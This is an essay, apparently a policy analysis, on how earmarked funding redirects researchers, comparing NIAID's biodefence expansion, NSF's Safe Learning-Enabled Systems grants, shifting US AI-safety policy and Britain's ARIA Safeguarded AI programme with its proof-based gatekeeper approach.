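| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
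|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to regular panels | 723 | 740 | 668 | 451 | 512 |
| Awards from regular panels | 222 | 228 | 225 | 144 | 119 |
| Applications to special panels | 153 | 45 | 73 | 522 | 470 |
| Awards from special panels | 54 | 27 | 39 | 197 | 123 |
| Success rate, all panels | 32% | 32% | 36% | 35% | 25% |

Awards from the regular panels fell by 46% between 2000 and 2004, but awards from the regular and special panels combined fell by 12%.

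In 2003, the regular panels made fewer awards because they received fewer applications. They funded 32% of proposals, a slightly higher share than in 2000, so reviewers had not become less willing to fund ordinary bacteriology. In 2004, applications to the regular panels recovered a little, but success rates fell in both kinds of panel.

The 2003 drop is the best evidence in these figures that biodefence drew applicants away, because it coincided with the arrival of the money and a sevenfold jump in applications to special panels. That jump may mean that many bacteriologists had switched to proposing biodefence work, or only that the special panels were mostly taking overflow from the regular ones. We can't tell which from the NIH's table, because it doesn't separate biodefence proposals from others.

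Biodefence is a weaker explanation for the 2004 fall. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which pays for much of the basic research on model microbes, did not receive the new money. Its awards through these panels fell from 94 in 2000 to 71 in 2004, while NIAID's barely changed, at 158 and 154. In a letter to researchers, the director of NIGMS (2005) attributed much of the decline in its success rate after 2003 to growing numbers of applications. The NIH also reported that grant numbers were falling across the agency. Some NIH scientists seem to have suspected a wider problem. Miller, in *NIH scientists criticize agency*, reported that 77 of them had written to complain that basic research was being neglected, but had avoided blaming biodefence.

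Comparing microbiology before and after 2001 would also capture other changes at the NIH. For example, *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation*, a 2025 study of NIH grants, found that the agency's funding calls outside its standard investigator grant had increased more than twentyfold since 1995, peaking in 2007. A researcher who felt in 2005 that targeted calls were crowding out open ones could therefore have been right without biodefence being the cause. The right comparison would be with a part of biology that depended on the same institutes but had no closely related biodefence programme, such as basic research on yeast or plant cells.

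### Displacing money and displacing people

Biodefence money can displace other work even when it is added to existing funding, because training new laboratory heads takes years and existing laboratories do most of the biodefence work at first. Suppose a field has 100 laboratories working on ordinary bacteria, and the government adds enough biodefence money to support 20 more. If 20 of the existing laboratories switch completely to biodefence, the budget for ordinary bacteriology stays the same, but only 80 laboratories remain to use it.

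NIAID's figures are much stronger evidence against the accusation that biodefence took money from other work than against the accusation that it took researchers. Asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, the institute didn't deny it. It replied that they would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and that scientists always move when a new field opens. It compared them to the influenza researchers who had helped with SARS without, it said, harming influenza research. This is a reasonable defence of the movement if biodefence was the more urgent subject.

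NIAID also pointed out that biodefence and other proposals had similar success rates in 2004, at 25.9% and 23.5%. But one would also expect similar rates if many researchers had moved into biodefence, because people switch to a subject with better odds until the extra competition removes the advantage.

There is little direct evidence about individual scientists. *Has biodefense gone overboard?*, a 2005 news feature in Science, described Patricia Kiley, a University of Wisconsin microbiologist who studied how bacteria sense oxygen. Money in her field had become scarce, and she was wondering whether to follow others into biodefence. A post on the blog Daily Kos repeats a claim by the Sunshine Project, a group critical of the biodefence expansion, that 97% of the scientists who led NIAID grants on six priority pathogens between 2001 and 2005 were new to such research. A high share is unsurprising,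 since so few people had studied these pathogens before. The second-hand figure also doesn't show whether the newcomers had left other subjects or had just finished their training.

Studies of publications have the same limitation. Morse reviews a study by Dias and colleagues, who found that anthrax and Ebola research had more papers, more new authors and a higher cost per paper after 2002. Morse cautions that new security rules alone can't explain the higher cost. The study shows that the favoured field grew, but measuring displacement would also require following authors in neighbouring fields.

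Switching to biodefence was probably easier for these scientists than switching topics was for most of those in Myers's study of what it costs to redirect research. NIAID noted that its biodefence grants covered processes common to many bacteria, such as how they secrete proteins or send chemical signals. A specialist in one of these processes could switch to a priority microbe and keep most of their methods. That would make bacteriologists easy to recruit, and their field likely to lose the most people.

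### When priorities changed again

Political interest in terrorism faded unevenly. The Department of Homeland Security's science budget fell from a peak of $1.3 billion in 2006 to about $700 million by 2011, according to Scientific American's *Science after 9/11*. NIAID's programme lasted much longer. NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, its budget request to Congress, records $1.95 billion in 2025 for outside research on biodefence and emerging infections. That is more than the whole biodefence budget of 2005 before adjusting for inflation, but considerably less after.

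In January 2026 NIAID's leaders announced that biodefence and pandemic preparedness would no longer be among its main aims. Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, argued that the institute's work had not prevented the COVID-19 pandemic or spared Americans a high death rate, and that it should concentrate on the illnesses people have now. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs a centre on emerging diseases at Boston University, replied that NIAID's earlier basic research had helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines in record time (*Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, Scientific American, originally from *Nature*). The article also describes orders to delete "biodefense" from the institute's web pages and to review grants in both areas, which together with other work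 on emerging infections took about a third of its budget.

The effect on researchers is not yet clear. The budget request would cut biodefence by 32% from its 2025 level, but HIV and the institute's other outside research by almost exactly the same proportion. Some biodefence projects may survive by being relabelled under the new heading of infectious disease, the opposite of the earlier relabelling.

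Some researchers who lose their grants will find it harder than others to leave biodefence. A scientist who studies a mechanism shared by many bacteria can go back to studying it in a harmless species. Laboratories built for dangerous pathogens have fewer other uses, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Nature* that few other American agencies could pay for this basic research. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had registered to work with the most tightly regulated agents, according to Morse. No study seems to have followed the microbiologists who moved into biodefence after 2001 through the rest of their careers.

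### Planning a new safety earmark

A new government fund for AI control research could draw researchers out of interpretability and evaluation even if the government cut no other funding. The risk is greatest where people are scarcer than money, which Coefficient Giving reports is already the case in AI safety. It is also greater between topics that require similar skills. A funding call for formal verification might draw few people from the rest of AI safety but many from teams that verify aircraft software or cryptography.

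Drawing researchers away from a neighbouring topic can still be worthwhile if the new topic matters more, but the funder should make that judgement openly. It could ask applicants what they have worked on for the past three years and what they would stop doing if they won a grant. Funding doctoral places and fellowships a year or two before the largest grants would give the field time to train new researchers instead of competing for existing ones.

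The funder should also define the new topic before the money arrives and apply the same definition to earlier grants. It could then track researchers in neighbouring fields, including those who never applied, and compare them with researchers in a more distant part of computer science. NIAID and its critics had to piece this comparison together four years later, using a public database not designed for it and review panels whose workload had changed.

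## The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, 2023–2026

The biodefence programme changed microbiology partly because it was so large. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to encourage AI safety research through a much smaller programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system has at least one component that learned its behaviour from data, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The programme was too small to draw large numbers of researchers away from neighbouring fields, but NSF's definition of safety strongly affected who could win the money. Most of the first winners studied robots, vehicles, power grids or automatic control, and only two of the 11 projects were about generative AI.

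### The terms of the call

NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered two sizes of grant. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over up to four. NSF planned up to five foundation and four synergy awards in each of two rounds. If NSF made all of these awards at the maximum amount, they would total exactly the $10 million it had budgeted for each year.

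Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $5 million, a quarter of the programme's money, for NSF to pass on to researchers. Its staff and those of its partner foundation, Good Ventures, could observe the review and read unsigned reviews, and NSF shares the winners' yearly reports with them. But NSF made the decisions, and the donors' employees could not take part in any proposal. Any influence the donors had on the research therefore came mainly through the choice of topic, before anyone applied. How good a bargain they got, with three public dollars for each private one, depends on what NSF would have funded otherwise.

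Every proposal needed four sections with fixed headings. If one was missing, NSF returned the proposal without reviewing it. The last column of the table gives hypothetical entries for a team working on a delivery robot.

| Section | What NSF required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The learned parts of the system, and why they suit it | A neural network that spots pedestrians |
| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, and why it is critical | The robot never hits anyone, because a collision could injure them |
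| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the system should be safe, and a computer-aided technique for establishing how safe it is | In daylight, with people at walking pace, a program calculates every path the robot could take |
| Validation | A plan to test the technique through simulation, prototypes and use in an actual system | Simulated streets, then a small robot in a car park |

NSF required applicants to specify end-to-end safety, meaning the safety of the whole system, and to give rigorous evidence for it. It accepted analysis backed by experiments in place of mathematical proof, and it conceded that checking a learned component against every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible".

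NSF also would not fund projects that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, although many people would call some of this work safety research. A more accurate image classifier, for example, makes a car safer. The exclusion was sensible because a large share of machine learning research could otherwise have qualified by being relabelled as safety research. Researchers could still propose safety research that would also make systems more capable.

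Research on securing systems against adversaries was also out of scope, possibly because NSF already had a separate programme on computer security. That ruled out most work on jailbreaks, in which users word their requests to get round a chatbot's safeguards. It was less clear whether the exclusion applied to AI control, which aims to protect people from the model rather than the model from attackers.

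### What the first round funded

NSF announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. They totalled $10.9 million, or about $1 million for each of the 11 projects. The table groups the projects by the kind of system they study, based on NSF's short summaries.

| System studied | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and automatic control | 6 | Princeton; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
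| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Learning methods with no particular system | 2 | Wisconsin; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgement. For example, NSF's summary of the Pennsylvania and Berkeley project doesn't mention a machine, so a stricter reader could move it to the last row. Robots, vehicles, control and power would still account for six of the 11 projects.

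NSF had not meant to exclude language models. Its call covered general-purpose systems that others might later apply in many areas, and its list of dangerous failures included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many AI safety researchers fear most. The call also mentioned reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, which is known as interpretability. None of the 11 summaries mentions work of that kind.

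The four sections probably had a lot to do with this. Engineers who build robot controllers are used to stating what must never happen, under which conditions, and how to check. It is much harder to write an end-to-end safety specification for a chatbot, because whether its advice is dangerous depends on who is asking and what they do with it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's investigators and other safety researchers, states that the programme was created because of autonomous systems, and that safety is just as important but "less well-defined" for chatbots and for tools that recommend medical treatment.

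Timing also mattered, because the first deadline, 26 May 2023, came only six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few university groups had built a research record on the safety of such models. No one outside NSF can tell without seeing the rejected proposals whether few language model researchers applied or whether reviewers preferred the roboticists.

The second deadline, in January 2024, gave applicants more time to respond to the rise of chatbots. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure under software control), lists two awards from that round, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University leads a project on testing, debugging and repairing self-driving cars that come close to crashing. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech is combining two ways for a machine to learn control, one in which it learns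 a model of how the world responds and uses it to plan, and another in which it learns directly which actions work. Neither project is about generative AI, but the two may not be representative, because NSF expected to make about nine awards in the round and a website on cyber-physical systems is unlikely to list chatbot projects.

### Whether the topic was new to the winners

A researcher's earlier grants give a rough idea of whether a call changed their direction. CPS-VO also lists grants that researchers presented at a meeting on cyber-physical systems, and the first two digits of each NSF award number show the year. Weiming Xiang of Augusta University, who is part of the project with Nebraska, already had a 2021 grant on trustworthy upgrades of machines that rely on machine learning and a 2022 grant on using data to model and control systems. Vamvoudakis had a 2022 grant on adversarial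 learning for systems that combine people and machines.

The Illinois project also grew out of existing relationships. Its leader, Naira Hovakimyan, is a professor of mechanical science, and her partner in South Carolina, Xiaofeng Wang, is a former postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, according to Tucker, who wrote about the award for the university. The third member, Shenlong Wang, came from computer science, so the grant may have added a collaborator without changing the research subject. Zhang is the most likely to have changed direction, because his laboratory mainly develops tools that help people write better software, and self-driving cars could be a new application for it.

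These four researchers are not a representative sample. Three appear on a website for their own field, which is likely to list people with a history in that field, and it is hard to judge the work from a grant's title. A proper check would need the papers of every investigator and of rejected applicants. Still, the pattern fits what the studies of targeted calls found about who applies.

The public abstract of Vamvoudakis's project, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, contains a 31-word sentence from NSF's call, with "high-stakes" changed to "complex". Its stated goal repeats the programme's objective almost word for word. Millar and colleagues did not match individual NIH proposals with the calls behind them, but here the link is plain. The overlap doesn't show that the research is unoriginal, and NSF staff may have edited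 the abstract, but the abstract gives very little information about what Vamvoudakis's team will do differently because of the call.

NSF might also have paid for some of this research anyway. In 2020, three years before the call, its standing programme on cyber-physical systems gave Mario Sznaier of Northeastern University a grant with nearly the same name, "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems". That programme also funded work on verified AI, safe autonomous driving and formal methods for learning-enabled robots. If NSF's ordinary panels would have funded half of the 11 projects, the call freed money in their budgets for other subjects, much as NIAID's biodefence budget began paying for existing studies of anthrax. The donors' $5 million would then have bought less new safety research than the three-to-one ratio suggests, but NSF has published nothing that shows how much less.

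### What the forum commenters predicted

A year before the call, writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers and donors read, had argued about whether NSF money would help their field. A January 2022 post, *Action*, asked readers to respond to an NSF request for ideas so that the agency would choose AI safety as a topic for a different programme, the Convergence Accelerator. The post quoted the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who said that a coordinated campaign had persuaded NSF to pick disinformation as a topic. That choice led to $9 million in grants, including one for her own research. Prospective recipients can therefore influence the earmarks they later compete for, which is a good reason to doubt that agencies choose topics only because they are neglected.

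Supporters of the campaign expected NSF's backing to make AI safety more respectable and to bring in researchers who would otherwise never have considered it. One supporter accepted that some of the money would be wasted but thought the extra good research would be worth it.

A sceptical commenter predicted that NSF would fund "something called 'AI safety'" that had little to do with what the forum's readers cared about. The commenter argued that experienced safety researchers would not bother with a process that could take more than six months, because donors already had more money than good applicants and their application forms were quick. The remaining applicants would be academics in neighbouring fields who could reframe their work as safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the related forum LessWrong, went further and called NSF's involvement "likely net-negative for the world". He said that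 people he knew in AI safety had regretted taking government money because it distorted their research, and that funders like NSF had derailed other fields, such as nanotechnology. He described this as a very rough outline and gave no checkable details.

The sceptical commenter was largely right about who would win. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, and a donor worried mainly about those risks would find most of the 11 projects only indirectly useful. But it is unfair to say that most of the winners were "reframing" their work. Research on how to stop a robot from hitting people was already safety research, and NSF had asked for it. The disagreement is about the definition of AI safety, and the donors accepted a broad one when they joined the programme.

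Some of the research could also be useful for more advanced systems. Researchers at Wisconsin, for example, aim to detect data unlike a model's training data, which matters for language models as well as cars. Harvard's and UCLA's projects are directly about generative models, although NSF's summaries don't show whether those teams were new to the subject.

Less is known about legitimacy and new entrants, because nobody seems to have counted the students and academics who moved into AI safety through the programme. The investigators' meeting in February 2025 brought the grant winners together with other safety researchers. The ASSET Center, which hosted it, said in *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* that the meeting would discuss themes from the wider AI safety community to broaden the programme's scope, which suggests that the organisers thought the programme had been too narrow.

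Another commenter had suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the exact computations inside a neural network. That would have excluded most of the roboticists. It would also have committed the programme more heavily to one agenda, while relying on a review process that the sceptics already distrusted.

### Promised guarantees and early results

In its announcement, NSF made large promises for the winning projects. Harvard's researchers would give "solid theoretical assurances" that AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. The UCLA team, with a grant of at most $1.5 million, would reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and discrimination, align AI with human values and build public trust. Virginia's project would expose failures in self-driving software and then ensure that they did not recur. Universities made promises too.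 Tucker wrote that the Illinois work would affect transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) introduced a University of Pennsylvania project on control by describing the spread of AI products since ChatGPT. Press officers write much of this material, so the proposals may have been more careful.

"Guarantee" also has a narrower meaning in this research than in a press release. The title of one of the Pennsylvania projects includes the word "conformal", which refers to a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and engineers have recorded its error on 99 earlier occasions. The 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres. If the next situation is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the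 100 places in the new ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it will be no larger than 0.8 metres. A robot that keeps well clear of everywhere within 0.8 metres of the predicted position therefore has a known level of protection, even if nobody understands how its neural network works. But the guarantee depends on the next situation being like the earlier ones, so it may fail on ice if all the recordings come from dry summer days.

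Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes the goal of its project with Nebraska as safety of the whole system, where several learned components interact with the physical world and must avoid hitting vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In slides with the same title from early 2025, Xiang (2025) listed three aims: a new language for specifying safety, verification methods that work on larger networks, and ways to assess whole systems. He reported progress on the verification methods.

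One way to verify a neural network is to calculate its reachable set, every output it could produce from a given range of inputs, and check that the set contains nothing dangerous. The calculation gets slow and imprecise as networks grow. Xiang's team replaced one network of 200 neurons with several networks of 20, each covering part of the input range. On recordings of handwriting movements, this gave tighter reachable sets and seems to have cut the computing time to between 0.08% and 3.6% of what the single network needed. The team also used the method on recorded data from a six-jointed industrial robot to predict its movements a tenth of a second ahead.

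Xiang's other result concerned compression, which makes a network small enough to run on cheap hardware but may change its behaviour. He measured the change by the maximal discrepancy,

ρ = max ‖*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)‖, over all inputs *x* in a set *X*,

where *f*₁ is the original network and *f*₂ the compressed one. Suppose engineers have shown that the original never steers within 5 degrees of a dangerous angle, for any input in *X*. If ρ is 2 degrees, the compressed network must stay at least 3 degrees away, so the proof of safety carries over with a smaller margin. Xiang tested eight ways of compressing networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, and then retrained the compressed networks to bring them closer to the originals. The subject is close to that of his 2021 grant on trustworthy upgrades.

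This is respectable work, and measuring the worst case is better than measuring average accuracy if the aim is safety, but it is a long way from a car that provably avoids cyclists. Xiang planned to integrate his methods into complete systems the following year with his partner in Nebraska, Hoang-Dung Tran. Tran leads the project and may have made progress on the other aims. Half of one project can't show how the other ten are doing. Still, it is natural to finish the components of such research before building the whole system, and a team that does so and runs out of time will miss the end-to-end result that NSF asked for.

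Later evidence should be better because NSF requires a final report and a public summary of outcomes within 120 days of a grant's end. If the first three-year grants began in late 2023, their summaries are due around the beginning of 2027. The investigators write the summaries, and NSF posts them unchanged. NSF said that the programme would succeed if developers of future systems could explain informally why their systems were safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Because NSF gave no date, number of developers or baseline for comparison, the programme can hardly fail this test, so the test will not help much in judging the results.

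### Federal priorities after 2024

NSF planned the programme for only two rounds and has since archived it. It does not seem to have named a successor, but it has continued to fund related work. In July 2025 it announced $100 million for AI research institutes, including one that studies safe AI assistants for mental health, according to the Santa Fe Institute. Santa Fe researchers are taking part in grants worth $20 million each, as much as the whole Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

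The closest thing to a successor is AI Forge, DARPA's joint programme with NSF. It funds interpretability and research on defending systems against attackers. NSF's first round included no project that NSF described as interpretability, and its call excluded research on defending against attackers. A group that hired staff to verify robot controllers in 2023 would probably have to change subject to compete for AI Forge money. The US government still funds research labelled AI safety, but within three years the earmarked money had moved to other topics and largely to other specialists.

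Elsewhere in government, the word "safety" became politically risky. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety soon after taking office in January 2025. A month later, Fortune (2025) described reports that the administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. A former senior official at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter in the short term, but the government would lose track of what the most powerful models could do.

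NIST also changed what it expected of outside scientists. It had set up a consortium alongside the institute so that companies, universities and other organisations could help develop ways to measure AI safety. In 2025 it sent members a revised agreement, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a WIRED article republished by EMEA Tribune. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to have, and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The agreement also no longer included developing tools to trace where content comes from and label synthetic content. Later that year the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a few months after Britain removed "Safety" from its institute's name.

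On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium too. The AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had grown to more than 280 organisations, became the NIST AI Consortium, with a new emphasis on innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. As The National (2026) reported, NIST linked the change to the president's AI Action Plan. The consortium has six task groups:

- draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements
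- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI
- open problems in the science of evaluation
- weaknesses of language models used in intelligence work, such as false reasoning, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack
- standard templates for documenting data, models and tests
- chemical and biological security

An AI safety researcher would recognise most of this list. The group on chemical and biological security existed before the change, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July says that much of the earlier work will continue. Some of the change is therefore relabelling, but some is a real change of purpose, particularly the promotion of American technology and the loss of the work on synthetic content.

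None of this redirected grant money, because the consortium doesn't give grants. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities with a partner but cannot pay it. Members contribute their own expertise, data, products or models. Universities that signed the revised agreement lost no research funding, while any that refused would have given up the chance to take part in NIST's discussions of measurement methods. The revision probably has little effect on what university researchers study.

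It would be hard to detect anyway. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. The new agreement limits members to a fixed statement about their participation, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance before publication. The accountability argument for earmarks doesn't apply when members aren't allowed to describe their work.

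The consortium shows how easily a new administration can redefine a government's safety work when it controls the wording. NIST amended a contract and required existing members to sign, without needing a new law or having to dissolve anything. Changing a research grant after the award is harder because the proposal is part of the terms. The two second-round projects on CPS-VO's list still have end dates in September 2027. Grant-holders face more danger when they seek their next grant, because the government may want something else by then. Researchers who expect this have good reason to choose work they could describe in several ways, which favours general methods over problems that only a safety programme would fund.

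### A smaller budget with a larger earmark

Existing grants are not entirely secure either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that federal research spending would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). When members asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up, he said he did not know the details.

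At the same hearing he announced $5 billion for the use of AI in science, to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. That is 250 times the budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and it is meant to increase scientists' use of AI, with safety at most a side issue. An earmark inside a shrinking budget also displaces other work more directly than biodefence funding did. If an agency's budget falls from $100 million to $95 million while the sum reserved for AI rises from $5 million to $10 million, funding for everything else falls from $95 million to $85 million. That is a cut of more than 10%, although the whole budget shrank by only 5%. NIAID could argue that its biodefence money was additional, but NSF will find it harder to say that about money taken from its existing budget.

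The White House budget office has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the change, saying that fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas and that NSF's awards would still depend on merit. NSF's public call in 2023 described which kinds of safety research it would accept. Under the proposed rule, an administration could change what the money supports by choosing different proposals, without rewriting the call.

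## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme: public money tied to one technical approach

NSF defined the kind of safety it wanted but let researchers choose the method, while ARIA, the British research agency, chose both. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, almost four times the size of NSF's, pays for a single approach in which people describe part of the world mathematically and an AI system has to prove that its actions there are safe enough. Within two years, AI had advanced faster than the programme's founder expected, and ARIA had cancelled plans for almost half of the money but kept the approach.

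### A model, a specification and a proof

At ARIA, a director runs each programme. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years developing the idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argued that testing can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Evaluators ask a model a finite list of questions, and users may later ask something else or build the model into a larger program that nobody tested. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across infinitely many plausible starting conditions.

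His proposed "gatekeeper" would work roughly as follows for an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid.

1. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid, including how uncertain they are about demand, weather and equipment.
2. They write a specification, which states in the model's terms what must not happen and how unlikely it has to be.
3. An AI system produces a controller for the grid and a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, separate program checks the certificate, and engineers use the controller only if it passes.

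Dalrymple's example of a specification is

P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The comparison with doing nothing excludes, for example, a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway.

A certificate should be much easier to check than to find. One kind, based on a mathematical object called a supermartingale, gives every state of the grid a non-negative risk score. The score is at least 1 in any blackout, and on average it never rises from one moment to the next. If the grid starts with a score of 1/10,000, the chance that it ever blacks out can't exceed 1/10,000, because a higher chance would push the average score above its starting value. Finding such a score may take an enormous search, but the checker only has to confirm that it has these properties, so nobody needs to trust the AI system that found it.

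Certifying a large neural network directly may be impractical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's first call for proposals, described backup controllers as the most promising alternative. Before the network acts, a verifier checks that a simpler controller could return the grid to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the simpler controller takes over.

### How ARIA divided £59 million

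ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for software teams, excluded "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees", so an interpretability or AI control group would have had to change its subject to compete. Theorists had more freedom, since ARIA said it would seriously consider alternatives to its listed techniques if they fitted a probabilistic and causal view of the world.

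The table shows the combined budgets from ARIA's calls. ARIA set separate budgets for social and legal questions, such as who should decide what risk is acceptable (ARIA, 2024), and for applications (ARIA, 2024).

| Part of the programme | First phase (£m) | Planned second phase (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Software and user interfaces | 14.2 | – | 14.2 |
| Social and legal questions | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
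| Machine learning | 1.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| Applications | 5.4 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| All parts | 27.5 | 29.3 | 56.8 |

The remaining £2.2 million of the £59 million may have been a reserve. The largest item was the second phase of machine learning, at £18 million, or about 31% of the budget.

### The award that ARIA cancelled

The machine learning work was meant to adapt the most capable AI models to write world models, search for certificates and train controllers. ARIA thought criminals or hostile states could misuse the results, so it wanted one secure organisation to do all the work.

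On 2 April 2025 ARIA offered £1 million to up to five teams, which would each spend three and a half months preparing a bid for the main award. In the call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA warned that it might choose none of them.

The main competition opened on 25 June with another call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The winner had to be a non-profit organisation based in Britain. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. Bidders needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Bids could include up to 40 pages on governance, security, money and staff, but no more than 10 on the technical plan. One technical question asked bidders to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. The deadline was 1 October.

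ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was supposed to develop.

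Dalrymple's account of the decision is unusually frank. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so close to the deadline. When he mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved on a call. The interview doesn't cover how this affected the bidders. Teams with a share of the £1 million had at least been paid to prepare, but the competition was open to others, who may have written long bids and sought donors for nothing.

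In early 2026, ARIA made a second cancellation. It dropped the £8.4 million second phase of applications, which would have used the method in physical systems, and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. The first-phase teams could finish their projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original plan was to keep the most powerful systems locked away and release only the narrower products that those systems had proved safe. That plan protects far fewer people if anyone can use a comparably powerful system directly. Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann replaced him as director.

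Ammann has written that the £18 million moved to the programme's tooling, which covers theory, software, interfaces and social questions. The published figures don't quite fit this. The two cancelled phases and the unassigned £2.2 million total £28.6 million, and ARIA has since offered £20 million for cybersecurity applications, which leaves £8.6 million for extra tooling. Either ARIA spent less than planned on other parts, or it expects to spend less than £20 million on cybersecurity, or some of the £18 million has in effect gone to applications. In any case, the money has stayed within the programme.

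### The two theses compared

In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis dated May 2026, Ammann acknowledges two of the changes: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

| | Thesis of early 2024 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capability | Leading models would need special training to write world models and find proofs | General-purpose AI agents will do this work in large numbers and need better tools for it |
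| International consensus | The most ambitious aim: rival developers agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees | Less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks were among the candidates | Cybersecurity, followed by physical systems as the tools mature |
| End date | None given | End of 2027 |
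| Success | An AI system that beats existing operations in at least one field, and an organisation using it in practice | "Credible proof points" and a toolkit, with the most important applications coming later from others |

The end date given in 2026 was already in the June 2025 call, so ARIA allowed no extra time for the programme's main applications when it changed them.

The new definition of success is easier to meet because people can argue about whether a proof point is credible more easily than about whether a product is in daily use. If the most important results are expected only after 2027, nobody can call the programme a failure for lacking them in 2027.

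The hope for consensus depended on a simple model of two rival developers who each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. Safe design delays most of AI's economic benefits, and Dalrymple calculated the share of value that remains as

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where α₀ is the share available during the first *T* years and γ discounts each later year by 5.33%. If safe design takes 10 years and delivers 17% of the value in the meantime, α is about 66%. The next table shows what one developer can expect, on a scale where 0 is a catastrophic accident and 1 is winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident.

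| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so an agreement on safe design could last, but only if both expected it to. In an August revision of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple described the current perception as 30 years of work and 3% of the value. Under those assumptions α is only 23%, and both developers are better off with mainstream AI. The programme was supposed to change that perception with a successful demonstration.

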